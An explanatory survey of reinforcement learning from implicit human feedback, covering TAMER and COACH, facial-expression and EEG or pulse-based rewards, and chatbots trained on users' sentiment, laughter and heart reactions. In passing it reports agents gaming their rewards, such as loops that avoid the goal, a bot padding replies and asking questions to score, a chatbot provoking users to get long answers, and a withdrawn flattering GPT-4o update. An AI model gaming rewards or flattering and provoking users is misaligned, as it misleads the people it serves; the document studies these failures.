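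### Immediate reward and the problem of loops

TAMER sets the discount factor γ to 0, so that only the immediate reward counts. Knox and Stone argue that a trainer who understands the task has already considered an action's long-term effects when judging it. A chess teacher, for example, approves of a sacrifice because of the win it makes possible. Adding the approval for later moves would count the same consequences again.

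Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, observed that people are biased towards giving positive reward. In tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, this bias can create "positive circuits", loops that earn an agent more than finishing the task would if it values future reward highly.

Suppose a robot is three steps from a door, and the task ends when it gets there. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step back. With γ = 0.95, walking to the door returns

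1 + 0.95 + 0.95² = 2.85

while stepping forward and back for ever returns

(1 − 0.5 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.95²) = 5.38

The best policy under this reward never reaches the door. If the trainer punished steps back as strongly as she rewarded steps forward, the loop would return only 0.51 and the robot would go to the door. Lowering the discount factor to γ = 0.5 also removes the problem, because with the original feedback, going to the door then returns 1.75 and the loop returns 1.00.

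Knox and Stone (2014) found a remedy that lets the agent keep planning ahead. They converted simple tasks that ended at the goal into continuing ones, so the agent could still receive reward after reaching the goal. This reduced the problems caused by mostly positive reward and sometimes resolved them. Facial feedback can cause the same problems when observers smile more often than they frown. An observer who finds a circling robot funny would also reward the circling directly.

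Experiments on how people teach also support treating their feedback as a comment on the learner's actions. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* used a virtual animal-training task to test whether teachers expect a learner to collect as much reward as possible or to take each reward or punishment as information about whether its action was right. The second hypothesis fitted people's feedback better, both when they judged isolated actions and when they taught a learner over time. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later defended the same conclusion in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

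These results are about people who know they are teaching. Someone who winces when a robot drops a cup isn't trying to tell the robot anything and may just be reacting to losing the cup. The case for setting γ to 0 is therefore weaker for spontaneous reactions than for key presses.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

TAMER's model treats approval as a function of the situation and the action. Knox and Stone suspected that it also changes over time, because trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing the green cells of a grid. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two runs it behaved accordingly. In the third run every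 dog took the same detour, which avoided the green cells but was not the shortest route.

Participants rated the first step of that detour on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved alright and −10.8 if it had behaved well. So people praised or scolded the same step depending on what they had come to expect.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

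A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then follows its current policy, and V is the return it can expect if it follows that policy from the start. The advantage is positive if the action is better than what the agent usually does. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent almost always takes the worst one, V is about 1 and the middle action has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent has learned to take the best one, V is about 3 and the middle action's advantage falls to about −1. The best action's advantage shrinks towards 0 as the agent adopts it, much as trainers gradually stop praising behaviour that has become routine.

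The COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the trainer's feedback directly as an estimate of the advantage. Positive feedback makes an action more probable and negative feedback makes it less probable, in proportion to the size of the feedback. COACH does not store a prediction of how much approval an action should receive, so it does no harm if the trainer gives less praise over time.

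In TAMER, weak praise can discourage the behavior it is meant to reward, as MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were present, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. That reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted approval for staying still below that for driving forward.

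The same robot learned all five tested behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but with TAMER it failed to learn those that combined simpler behaviours. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked, so ordinary users might not see the same difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw screen images in the game Minecraft.

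Emotional reactions probably depend on expectations at least as much as deliberate ratings do. A person who is delighted when a robot first picks up a cup will hardly smile at the hundredth cup. A system that treats smiles as a fixed measure of quality would record the missing smile as a decline in the robot's performance.

### From buttons to faces

The simplest way to teach a robot from facial reactions is to classify the person's emotion and give each emotion a fixed score. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes how Joost Broekens tried this in 2007, assigning preset values to a person's expressions and adding them to the robot's task reward. The person wore nine stickers on their face to help the software recognize the expressions. The robot learned significantly faster with this extra reward.

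Because the robot maximises the sum of the task reward and the smile bonus, their relative size affects what it learns to do. If delivering a cup earns 1 point and a smile earns 0.5, a robot that gets three smiles by clowning earns more than one that delivers the cup. Designers can avoid this problem by giving the bonus a special form that leaves the best policy unchanged. But even if the software often misreads the face, the robot still learns its job from the task reward.

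Arakawa and colleagues proposed DQN-TAMER in 2018. It also uses a fixed mapping, but it converts the detected emotion into TAMER feedback, so a facial expression replaces a key press. Cui and colleagues point out that DQN-TAMER uses an existing expression classifier and that its mapping was not optimised for the task. If people smile at a robot's mistakes, a fixed mapping will reward those mistakes even if the classifier detects smiles accurately.

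Li and colleagues mention two robots for children that also relied on preset formulas. One, a tutor for preschoolers, used a weighted sum of the child's measured valence and engagement as its reward. The other, a chess companion, used the change in the child's valence from before to after an empathic response, so that a child who was cheerful throughout wouldn't make every response look successful.

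### The face as an input

The agent in *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) received its reward from a button and used the user's face to predict that reward. In a simulated task based on the control of artificial arms, the agent had to choose a grip for an object and then move forward to grasp it. If the choice was wrong, the user could press the button, which gave the agent a reward of −5 and sent it back to the start. Every other step gave a reward of 0.

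The agent made ten decisions per second, and its only information about the situation was the positions of 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth. It learned from the button presses which facial configurations tended to come before a penalty. Eventually, it switched from grip to grip until the user's expression looked approving, then moved forward.

In the hardest version of the task, every object was new. Over 15 grasps, the user pressed the button an average of 137.4 times with the face-valuing agent and 623.6 times with a comparison agent that did not use the face. When there were only two grips to choose from, though, the comparison agent did better because it could quickly learn the right choices from the button alone.

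The large difference with new objects partly reflects a weak comparison. The right grip was the one whose width matched the object's, but the comparison agent received only an identity code for each object. A new code gave it no information about which grip to use, whereas an agent that received the widths could have learned a rule that also worked for new objects. All the results also came from one well-trained user, whom the researchers had asked to make simple, repeatable expressions. The user did not know which agent was running, which at least prevented deliberate favouritism.

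Using the face as an input limits one kind of distortion. The agent gets no reward for a smile itself, which is useful only as long as it predicts that the user won't press the button. If the agent found a way to make the user smile while still choosing bad grips, the penalties would continue and the smile would lose its predictive value. The drawback is that the agent never learns the task itself, so it has no basis for choosing a grip when it can't see a face.

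### Learning to read the trainer's face

Li and colleagues wanted to replace key presses with feedback that a model predicts from the trainer's face. They collected data at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros for up to 15 minutes. The researchers kept the data from 498 of them. The agents used TAMER and learned only from key presses, while a camera recorded the trainers. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the agent, and asked them to make expressions that matched their key presses. Some groups, usually families or friends, also saw a leaderboard that compared their agents.

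The researchers then trained a neural network on two-second video clips, each centred on a key press, to predict whether the press was positive or negative. They tested it only on people whose videos were not in the training data. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Key presses only | 66% |
| Asked to use facial expressions | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
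| Leaderboard and asked to use facial expressions | 78% |

The best accuracy therefore came from people who were competing with their families and posing for the camera. The 66% figure is most relevant to a robot learning from people who are not deliberately showing it their reactions.

Li and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether such predictions are good enough to learn from. They replaced each key press in the recorded training sessions with the network's prediction and trained new agents on the result. In the first three conditions, the agents did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the last, they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that learned from the true sign of every key press. Both scores are low, since completing a level earns 100 points. This is partly because trainers often moved on to behaviours that earned no points,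 such as picking up mushrooms, and their agents stopped running towards the end of the level.

Agents that learned from the original key presses recovered from this drop, but agents that received only the sign did not. The original feedback also had a magnitude, because TAMER's credit assignment weights each press and adds up presses made in quick succession. Even a perfect classifier of approval and disapproval would therefore have lost useful information. Li and colleagues suggest predicting a numerical value instead. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) cites earlier research in which evaluations on a wider scale trained agents more successfully.

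The simulation also avoided two difficulties of real use. The key presses marked exactly when the trainer was evaluating, whereas a robot with only a camera would have to detect those moments. The recorded game came from an agent that had learned from real key presses, so the network's mistakes never changed what the trainer saw next. Li and colleagues considered a live test premature, partly because someone may smile for reasons unrelated to the agent.

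### EMPATHIC and the formal problem

The participants in these earlier studies knew that they were training something, and most were asked to be expressive. Cui and colleagues tried to learn from people who were only watching. They formally defined the task as learning from implicit human feedback, which they describe by the list

⟨S, A, T, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩

S and A are the sets of possible situations and actions, T gives the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, d₀ describes how episodes start, and γ is the discount factor. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem has all of these and a reward the agent can observe. Here the reward function Rᴴ represents what the person watching wants, and the agent can't observe it. The agent can observe only the person's reactions, which make up the set Xᴴ. The function Ξ gives the probability of each reaction, depending on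 what the agent has done and on Rᴴ. The agent has to infer Rᴴ from the reactions and maximise the return under it.

To learn how reactions relate to reward, the researchers needed recordings of people whose wishes they knew, so they paid observers according to the agent's score in the taxi game, where passengers add points and collisions subtract them. Each of the 17 observers started with $12 in poker chips, spent $4 to lease a taxi for each of three episodes, and gained or lost chips with its score. They could choose the taxi's appearance, which didn't affect its driving but was meant to make them care about the taxi. The taxi followed a preset policy that sometimes headed for passengers and sometimes for roadblocks or parked cars, so observers had both gains and losses to react to.

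The OpenFace software extracted facial muscle movements and head position from each video frame. The researchers also computed how fast the head position was changing, to capture nods and shakes. A neural network, called the reaction mapping, took these features from a short period after each event and estimated the probability that the event had been worth +6, −1 or −5. The researchers gave the network no information about the game so that they could later use it for a different task.

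Credit assignment is harder with facial reactions than with button presses because their timing varies more. People typically press a button 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. In the taxi videos, facial and head gestures were likely to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. Frowns tended to follow bad events, and nods tended to follow good ones. Smiles were common but did not correlate strongly with either, although several earlier systems had given them a fixed meaning.

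### From reactions to a reward function

The taxi agent knew that one type of object was worth +6, one −1 and one −5, but not which was which. This leaves six possible reward functions. The agent started by giving each the same probability and updated these probabilities after every event by Bayes' rule:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) · P(m)

Here m is a possible reward function, q is the event and x is the observer's reaction. For each m, the agent finds the value of q under m and multiplies the probability of m by the probability that the reaction mapping assigned to that value. It then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

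Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger and the mapping outputs 50% for +6, 30% for −1 and 20% for −5. The agent's probability that passengers are worth +6 then rises from one third to 50%. If four more passengers bring the same output, it rises to 92%. Weak evidence adds up quickly, but the calculation treats the reactions as independent given the reward. An observer who always looks pleased would make the agent just as confident of a wrong answer.

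Before relying on software, the researchers checked whether people could do the task. Six of them watched the observers' faces next to a version of the game in which coloured masks hid what the objects were, and then ranked the three objects by reward. They measured success with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

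Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and 0 on average for random guesses. Three objects form three pairs, so a ranking with one pair in the wrong order scores (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33.

The six researchers averaged 0.209, so they ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly. The best scored 0.569 and was the only one who did significantly better than guessing after a correction for multiple tests. One scored below 0. The faces therefore contained some information about the rewards, but most of the researchers could not extract much of it.

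To test the reaction mapping, Cui and colleagues held out one episode from each observer. The mapping's rankings beat random guessing with p = 0.0024, meaning that guessing would do this well only about once in 400 tries. The network had also been trained to predict smiles, frowns and other gestures that two researchers had marked in the videos. Without this auxiliary task, the result was weaker but still significant (p = 0.0207). Because the held-out episodes came from the same people as the training episodes, the test did not show that the mapping works on new people.

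### Live sessions and transfer to a robot

Ten new observers took part in a live test, in which the taxi changed its behaviour while they watched. Because of the pandemic, the researchers recruited friends and ran the sessions at home, without payment or a practice round. The taxi earned a higher return than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions, and the difference was significant in eight. Cui and colleagues think the informal conditions made the results worse, since unpaid observers had less reason to care about the score. But friends of the researchers may also have watched more attentively than strangers would.

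Beating a random policy is a weak test, because the taxi could already plan a good route once it knew which objects to look for. A stricter test is to compare it with a taxi that picks one of the six reward functions at random. Two of the six rank passengers first, which is enough for nearly optimal driving, so a random pick would succeed a third of the time. In the experiment, one of these two was the most probable function at the end of seven sessions out of ten. Random picks would do at least that well only about 2% of the time, so the reactions did help. However, the agent became confident of the answer in only three sessions.

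The researchers also applied the mapping to a robot arm that was supposed to put aluminium cans in a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original observers each watched seven of eight preset movements, which earned +2 for a can, −1 for another object or 0 if nothing went into the bin. Since these movements lasted much longer than a taxi event, they averaged the mapping's estimates of how positive each reaction was, first over the whole movement and then over all observers. The resulting ranking of the eight movements correlated with the true ranking (tau = 0.70, p = 0.034).

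This is the best evidence that a reaction mapping can carry over from one task to another. But the result depends on pooling many people's reactions, whereas a robot at home would usually have only one or two people to learn from. The robot also did not learn in this test, since the software only evaluated movements that the researchers had programmed.

The taxi game had only three reward values, and the mapping could not easily distinguish two of them because reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 looked very similar. It was therefore better at detecting that something had gone wrong than at judging how bad it was. When the researchers started the agent with a 90% belief in a reward function that swapped these two losses, the error was harder to correct than any other wrong belief they tried. The distinction hardly matters for a taxi that can avoid both obstacles, but it does for a robot that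 must choose between being slow and breaking something.

Cui and colleagues also tried to predict other quantities from the faces, including the advantage, which MacGlashan and colleagues consider a good model of human feedback. None of these models did better on new data than predicting the average. One likely reason is that successive moments of video look almost the same, while the advantage can change completely between them. The failure therefore doesn't show that facial reactions are independent of expectations, and the researchers list changing expectations among the influences their model leaves out.

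Cui and colleagues' observers sat in an isolated room with nothing else to watch. Their average age was 20, and most were computer science students. In a kitchen or an office, people attend to their own work, so the system would first have to determine whether an expression was related to the robot. The researchers call this the natural next step.

More recent studies detect people's reactions in other ways. The object-exchange study *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* used a general vision-language model instead of a network trained specifically on facial movements. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* and *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, both from 2025, use brain signals instead of facial expressions. An observer with a blank or polite expression can still provide these signals, but must wear a sensor.

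## Learning from brain activity and bodily responses

People have little control over the blood flow in their fingers or their brain's response to a mistake. Researchers have used both kinds of signal to train robots and game agents. Some decode an observer's brain activity to detect whether the observer noticed an error. Others train a model to predict how a person's body or face would respond to a situation, and use its predictions to reward the agent.

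### The error-related potential

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage changes on the scalp through electrodes, usually mounted in a cap. When a person notices a mistake, the voltage briefly dips within the next second, a response called the error-related potential. It occurs both when people make a mistake themselves and when they watch a machine make one. A single dip is hard to find in a noisy recording, so researchers train a classifier on many labelled examples to estimate the probability that a segment of EEG contains one. The agent's reward decreases as this probability rises.

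The error-related potential is closer to a judgement than to an emotion. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, point out that it follows errors people see, hear or feel by touch, in many tasks. It indicates that the observer thinks something went wrong, but not whether they were annoyed, amused or indifferent. Someone who laughs when a robot drops a cup will probably still produce one, so training on this signal is less likely to reward the robot for amusing mistakes. The judgement can be mistaken. If an observer wrongly believes that a robot should turn left, a correct right turn looks like an error, and an unexpectedly clever move might also look like one.

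Xu and colleagues recorded people who silently watched an agent play three simple games on a grid. In Catch it moved a cart under a falling egg, in Maze it looked for a route to a target, and in Wobble it moved a cursor left or right. The agent moved every 1.5 seconds, so it was fairly clear which move each response was about. The researchers measured the probability that the classifier gives a response to a wrong move a higher error score than a response to a right one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. For five observers, the classifier averaged 0.89 in Maze, 0.83 in Catch and 0.77 in Wobble.

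Labeling the training examples requires knowing the right moves, and someone who already knows them for the game the agent is supposed to learn has little need for brain signals. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on Catch, where the right move is obvious, and used it unchanged on Maze. It still scored 0.81 there, but a classifier trained on Wobble scored only 0.69.

The simplest way to use the classifier is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever the classifier detects an error during training. In Maze this took about 2,070 judgements per agent, which would require 52 minutes of watching. Each session lasted under 15 minutes, so the researchers must have reused recorded responses to test this method. In their preferred method, observers watched 20 sample games, about 13 minutes of play, before training began. The researchers fitted a model of the observer's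 policy to the decoded judgements and used it to calculate a reward for every move, including moves nobody had watched.

The agent received this reward in addition to the game's own reward. The added reward's weight started at 3 and halved about every 55 episodes, so decoding errors had little influence late in training. Agents trained with both rewards learned about 2.25 times as fast as those trained with only the game's.

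Xu and colleagues also asked online workers to judge a maze agent's moves by pressing keys. With 1.5 seconds per move, workers who responded at least half the time caught 53% of the wrong moves and confirmed 74% of the right ones. On recordings from 12 people, the EEG classifier caught an average of 73% of the wrong moves and confirmed 70% of the right ones. The classifier caught a larger share of the errors, but anonymous workers at home may have paid less attention than people wearing an EEG cap in a laboratory.

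### From a recording to a policy

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* describes a full pipeline for a robot arm. The EEG recordings came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot that sometimes acted unexpectedly. The researchers kept only frequencies between 1 and 20 hertz, extracted two seconds of EEG for each robot action, and labelled each segment as error or no error.

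A brain-signal system often starts with a calibration session, in which the user watches known errors and the classifier adapts to that user's responses. Here, the researchers trained each person's classifier on recordings from the other eleven participants, so it needed no calibration. It was right 70% to 90% of the time for most participants, but barely better than chance for some.

If the classifier's error probability is p, the brain signal contributes a reward of

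r = 1 − p

An action with an error probability of 0.8 receives a reward of 0.2, and one with a probability of 0.1 receives 0.9. The researchers combined this reward with one for success and a penalty for collisions. The Soft Actor-Critic algorithm stored each step with its reward and used these steps repeatedly to update the policy. One part of the algorithm estimated each action's return, and another made high-return actions more probable while keeping some variety in the arm's choices.

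The simulated arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a goal without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or a piece of bread. The researchers compared the EEG reward with a sparse reward, which covered only success and collisions, and a hand-made dense reward, which also scored how closely the arm followed a good path. The results for the last third of training were:

| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency (higher is better) | Deviation from ideal path |
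|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Sparse plus EEG | 39% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Hand-made dense | 54% | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The EEG reward clearly helped, but its success rate was 15 points below that of the dense reward, a larger gap than the paper's word "comparable" suggests. Its paths were also no more efficient than those from the sparse reward. The researchers say this is expected because people prefer a robot to keep its distance from obstacles. However, they measured deviation from a path they had defined themselves, so the result doesn't show what the 12 participants preferred.

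### Replayed recordings

None of the 12 participants saw the simulated arm. The software replayed their responses recorded earlier with a different robot, and the paper does not explain how it matched these to the arm's movements. If it played an error response whenever the arm made a bad move, a programmed rule must already have identified the move as bad. The experiment would then show that an agent can learn from a programmed reward despite realistic decoding errors, which is a useful result but a much weaker one than showing that it can learn from a person. If the software instead played the recordings in their original order, the reward was unrelated to the arm's movements.

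Xu and colleagues' main experiment is stronger in this respect, because their observers watched the game that the agent later learned. But the observers finished watching before training began, so their responses could not change as the agent improved.

A live observer would also have to watch for about 83 hours if each of the arm's 150,000 training steps were judged from its own two seconds of EEG. An arm in continuous motion also makes no distinct moves, so the software would have no exact time at which to look for a response.

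Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, replayed recordings from the same dataset to train a seven-joint arm on a similar task. They used the formula

total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

where α is the weight of the brain signal. An uncertain reading of p = 0.5 now adds nothing, whereas under the earlier formula it earned half a point. They trained the arm with several weights:

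| Weight α | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

At a weight of 0.5, the arm did worse than with no brain signal, although it had the fewest collisions. Kim and colleagues think that a high weight amplifies noise in the signal and makes the arm too cautious. Success varied a lot between runs, so the differences between neighbouring weights may be due to chance. The earlier arm study tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.7 gave the best results. Its formula and task were different, so designers can't just copy a weight from one system to another. To find a good weight, they need another measure of success, which they may not have if they turned to brain signals because the task was hard to specify.

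### Blood oxygen and calibration

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen in the front of the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but the signal lags by 5 to 7 seconds. In a game like Mountain Car, where actions come about every 150 milliseconds, the agent would take 33 to 47 more actions before the response arrived, which makes credit assignment much harder.

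In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, 25 people watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. The agents they watched performed well at first, then sometimes switched to a worse policy for the rest of the episode. The researchers trained classifiers to detect from the participants' brain signals whether the agent was performing well. They did not use the classifiers' output to train any agents.

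Classifiers trained and tested on data from the same person had an average F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.50 for guessing. This score may be too high because the windows of signal overlapped. If neighbouring windows ended up in both the training and the test data, some of the test data had also been used for training. Classifiers trained on a group scored between 0.44 and 0.54 on people outside that group, about the same as guessing. Further training on a fifth of the new person's data raised the scores to between 0.52 and 0.57.

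Learning from a reward this noisy would require many reactions, and each new user would first have to watch an agent whose mistakes the designers already know. The EEG classifiers for the robot arm did work on new people, perhaps because they only had to recognise a short response at a known moment.

A calibrated classifier may also become less accurate over time, because electrodes rarely sit in exactly the same place twice and people's attention varies. None of these studies reports testing a classifier on the same person on another day. The fNIRS participants described watching the lander and Flappy Bird as "boring" after only a few minutes. The earlier EEG study suggests updating the classifier occasionally, but its own classifier stayed fixed during training.

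### A driver's pulse as the agent's own reward

In another design, nobody has to wear a sensor while the agent learns. For *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) first recorded four people driving a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes each, with a sensor on one finger to measure the pulse. When people are startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, which shrinks the pulse wave in the finger. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the size of this wave from the driver's view of the road, on a scale from 0 to 1 where low values indicate stress.

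The network then supplied part of the reward for an agent learning to drive in the same maze:

total reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse size

The agent earned a task reward for speed, distance from the start or reaching a goal, and lost 10 points for each collision. With λ = 1 it learned only from this task reward, and with λ = 0 only from the predicted pulse. Intermediate values such as 0.25 gave the best combination of fast learning and good driving. The pulse reward helped because it fell as the car approached a wall, whereas the collision penalty came only after a crash.

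When the pulse had too much weight, the car stayed safe by barely moving. Suppose driving earns a task reward of 1 and a predicted pulse reward of 0.6, while standing still earns 0 and 0.9. With a task weight of λ = 0.25, driving is worth 0.70 and standing still 0.68. With λ = 0.1, driving is worth 0.64 and standing still 0.81. McDuff and Kapoor also tried reducing the pulse's share of the reward from 100% in the first episode to about 1% by episode 95. The car then drove for longer between collisions than with λ fixed at 0.25.

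As with a standard reward model, the agent can exploit the network's mistakes but can't influence anyone's feelings while it trains. The pulse reflects arousal rather than valence, so a driver thrilled by a fast bend might show the same small pulse wave as a frightened one, and the agent would learn to avoid the bend in both cases.

The network might only have learned to estimate the distance to the nearest wall, so McDuff and Kapoor replaced the network with a reward based on the exact distance. The pulse-based agent did better, which suggests that the drivers' responses contained information beyond that distance. However, the driving results they present come from the model of a single driver, whose pulse the network had predicted least accurately, though they report that the other models gave similar data.

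### Predicted smiles as a guide to exploration

Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, used smiles to encourage a simulated car to explore. They filmed five drivers, who had no instructions except to explore a maze, and trained a network to predict from the driver's view how likely a smile was. A separate policy had learned to steer by imitating a human driver. At each step the car chose the steering angle with the highest value of

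probability under the imitation policy + w × predicted smile

where w is the weight of the smile. The researchers set it to 6. If the imitation policy gives going straight a probability of 0.7 and turning left 0.2, and the predicted smiles are 0.1 and 0.2, going straight scores 1.3 and turning left 1.4, so the car turns left. The smile prediction changes the car's choices directly, without any further training of the policy.

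The researchers let the car drive for 2,000 seconds under each policy, restarting it at a random place after every collision:

| Policy | Seconds before a collision | Area covered per run | Area covered per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.9 | 727 m² | 13.8 m² |
| Imitation plus predicted pulse | 87.6 | 953 m² | 10.9 m² |
| Imitation plus predicted smile | 79.8 | 1,059 m² | 13.3 m² |

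The smile-guided car explored more area per run than the one that only imitated because it drove for longer without crashing, though it covered slightly less ground per second. The predicted smiles may therefore have worked mainly by steering it away from walls. Zadok and colleagues instead attribute the larger area to the role of positive emotion in curiosity.

The images that the car collected were still useful for training a vision model, which the researchers then adapted to other tasks. When dividing a scene into its parts, the model reached a given accuracy with about half as many episodes as it needed with images from the imitation policy.

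They chose the weights by trial. For the pulse version, coverage was highest at w = 2. They did not report what happens when the smile has too much weight. They also did not compare the smile prediction with a simple preference for open space, so it is unclear whether the smiles contributed anything.

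## Training chatbots on the reactions of real users

Users of a text chatbot show many of their reactions in the conversation, such as by laughing, complaining, saying thank you or stopping their replies. Researchers began training chatbots on such reactions in small experiments around 2019. In 2025, Meta reported a live test of chatbot versions that it had trained to attract heart emojis.

### Sentiment and laughter as rewards

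In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained dialogue models on rewards they calculated from users' replies. They put more than 40 small models on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot responses. A bot earned reward if the user's reply expressed positive sentiment or contained laughter, measured by counting each "ha". It also earned reward for long conversations, for responses close in meaning to the user's message, and for asking questions.

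The models learned offline, from stored conversations, so that the researchers could test them before release. Microsoft had deleted a chatbot in 2016 after it picked up offensive language within a day. However, a model that learns offline can't try out a sentence to see how people respond. It estimates the return from each of 20,000 possible next words and picks the word with the highest estimate. These estimates are least reliable for words that rarely appear in the stored data, so the highest estimate is often the one with the largest error.

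One bot trained this way asked a question in every turn because questions earned reward. It also filled each response to the maximum length with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". The researchers solved this with a KL penalty, like the one in RLHF, which kept the bot's language close to that of the model it started from. With the penalty, the bots wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful, polite and supportive.

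To compare the rewards, Jaques and colleagues also trained a separate bot on each one. Paid online workers chatted with the bots and rated them on five seven-point scales, including fluency and empathy. The bot trained on users' sentiment got the highest total, 15.4 out of 35. The bot trained on laughter got 13.0, as did the one trained on users' upvotes and downvotes. Laughter and votes were rare, whereas software can estimate the sentiment of almost any reply.

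In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with 45,179 pairs and 80 raters. The totals were 14.4 for sentiment, 14.3 for laughter and 14.5 for votes, each plus or minus about 2 points, so sentiment no longer had an advantage. The best bot, with 15.5, was rewarded for not repeating itself, which doesn't depend on users' reactions.

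None of the trained bots beat the starting model, whose ratings totaled 16.0. A bot trained on a combination of rewards drew the most positive reactions from users, but its ratings totaled only 11.3. The trained bots repeated themselves more, and the researchers suspect that they settled on a narrow range of conversations that earned high rewards in the limited data.

### Which reaction to reward

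Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared several user reactions using 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot. They trained a classifier for each reaction to predict whether a bot message would get it. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate responses and sent the one the classifier scored highest. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot, so it could only send responses it might have written anyway.

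Paid workers compared the chosen responses with those of the unmodified chatbot, and a language model checked them for controversial or unfriendly content. Net preference in the table is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost:

| Predicted reaction | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
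| Reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Only the gains for 20-word replies and joyful replies were statistically significant. Pang and colleagues think the chatbot sometimes got replies by provoking people, since an angry user may well write a long answer. Selecting for joy halved the share of controversial messages, but they point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as a user's indignation about an injustice or distress about a bad day.

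### Meta's choice of heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart emoji, which is easier to interpret than a typed reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts as a training reward.

They first compared how well hearts, thumbs-up ratings and thumbs-down ratings predicted retention, meaning whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. Their analysis controlled for differences in first-day activity, such as the number of prompts. A 10-percentage-point higher rate of heart reactions on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up ratings and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down ratings.

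The odds are the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving. If 20% of users stay, the odds are 0.25. Raising the odds by 8% gives 0.27, which means 21.3% of users stay. Users add a heart to only about 0.1% of all messages, so this is a small effect for a large difference in hearts.

The correlation also doesn't show that responses which attract hearts make people stay, because users who already enjoy chatting with the bot may both send more hearts and come back more often. People can return out of habit or loneliness, so retention is an imperfect measure of whether a chatbot serves them well. Thumbs-up ratings have risks too, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

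### Predicting which responses get hearts

A random sample of one million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts. Han and colleagues therefore built a dataset of one million examples in which 10%, or 100,000, had hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of the conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's response and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability p of a heart, using the loss

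−log p for a response with a heart, and −log(1 − p) for one without

Hearts are about 100 times as common in this dataset as in real use, so the model may overestimate the chance of a heart, though it can still rank responses correctly. The labels are a bigger problem, because most satisfied users send no reaction, which makes a label of 0 weak evidence of dissatisfaction.

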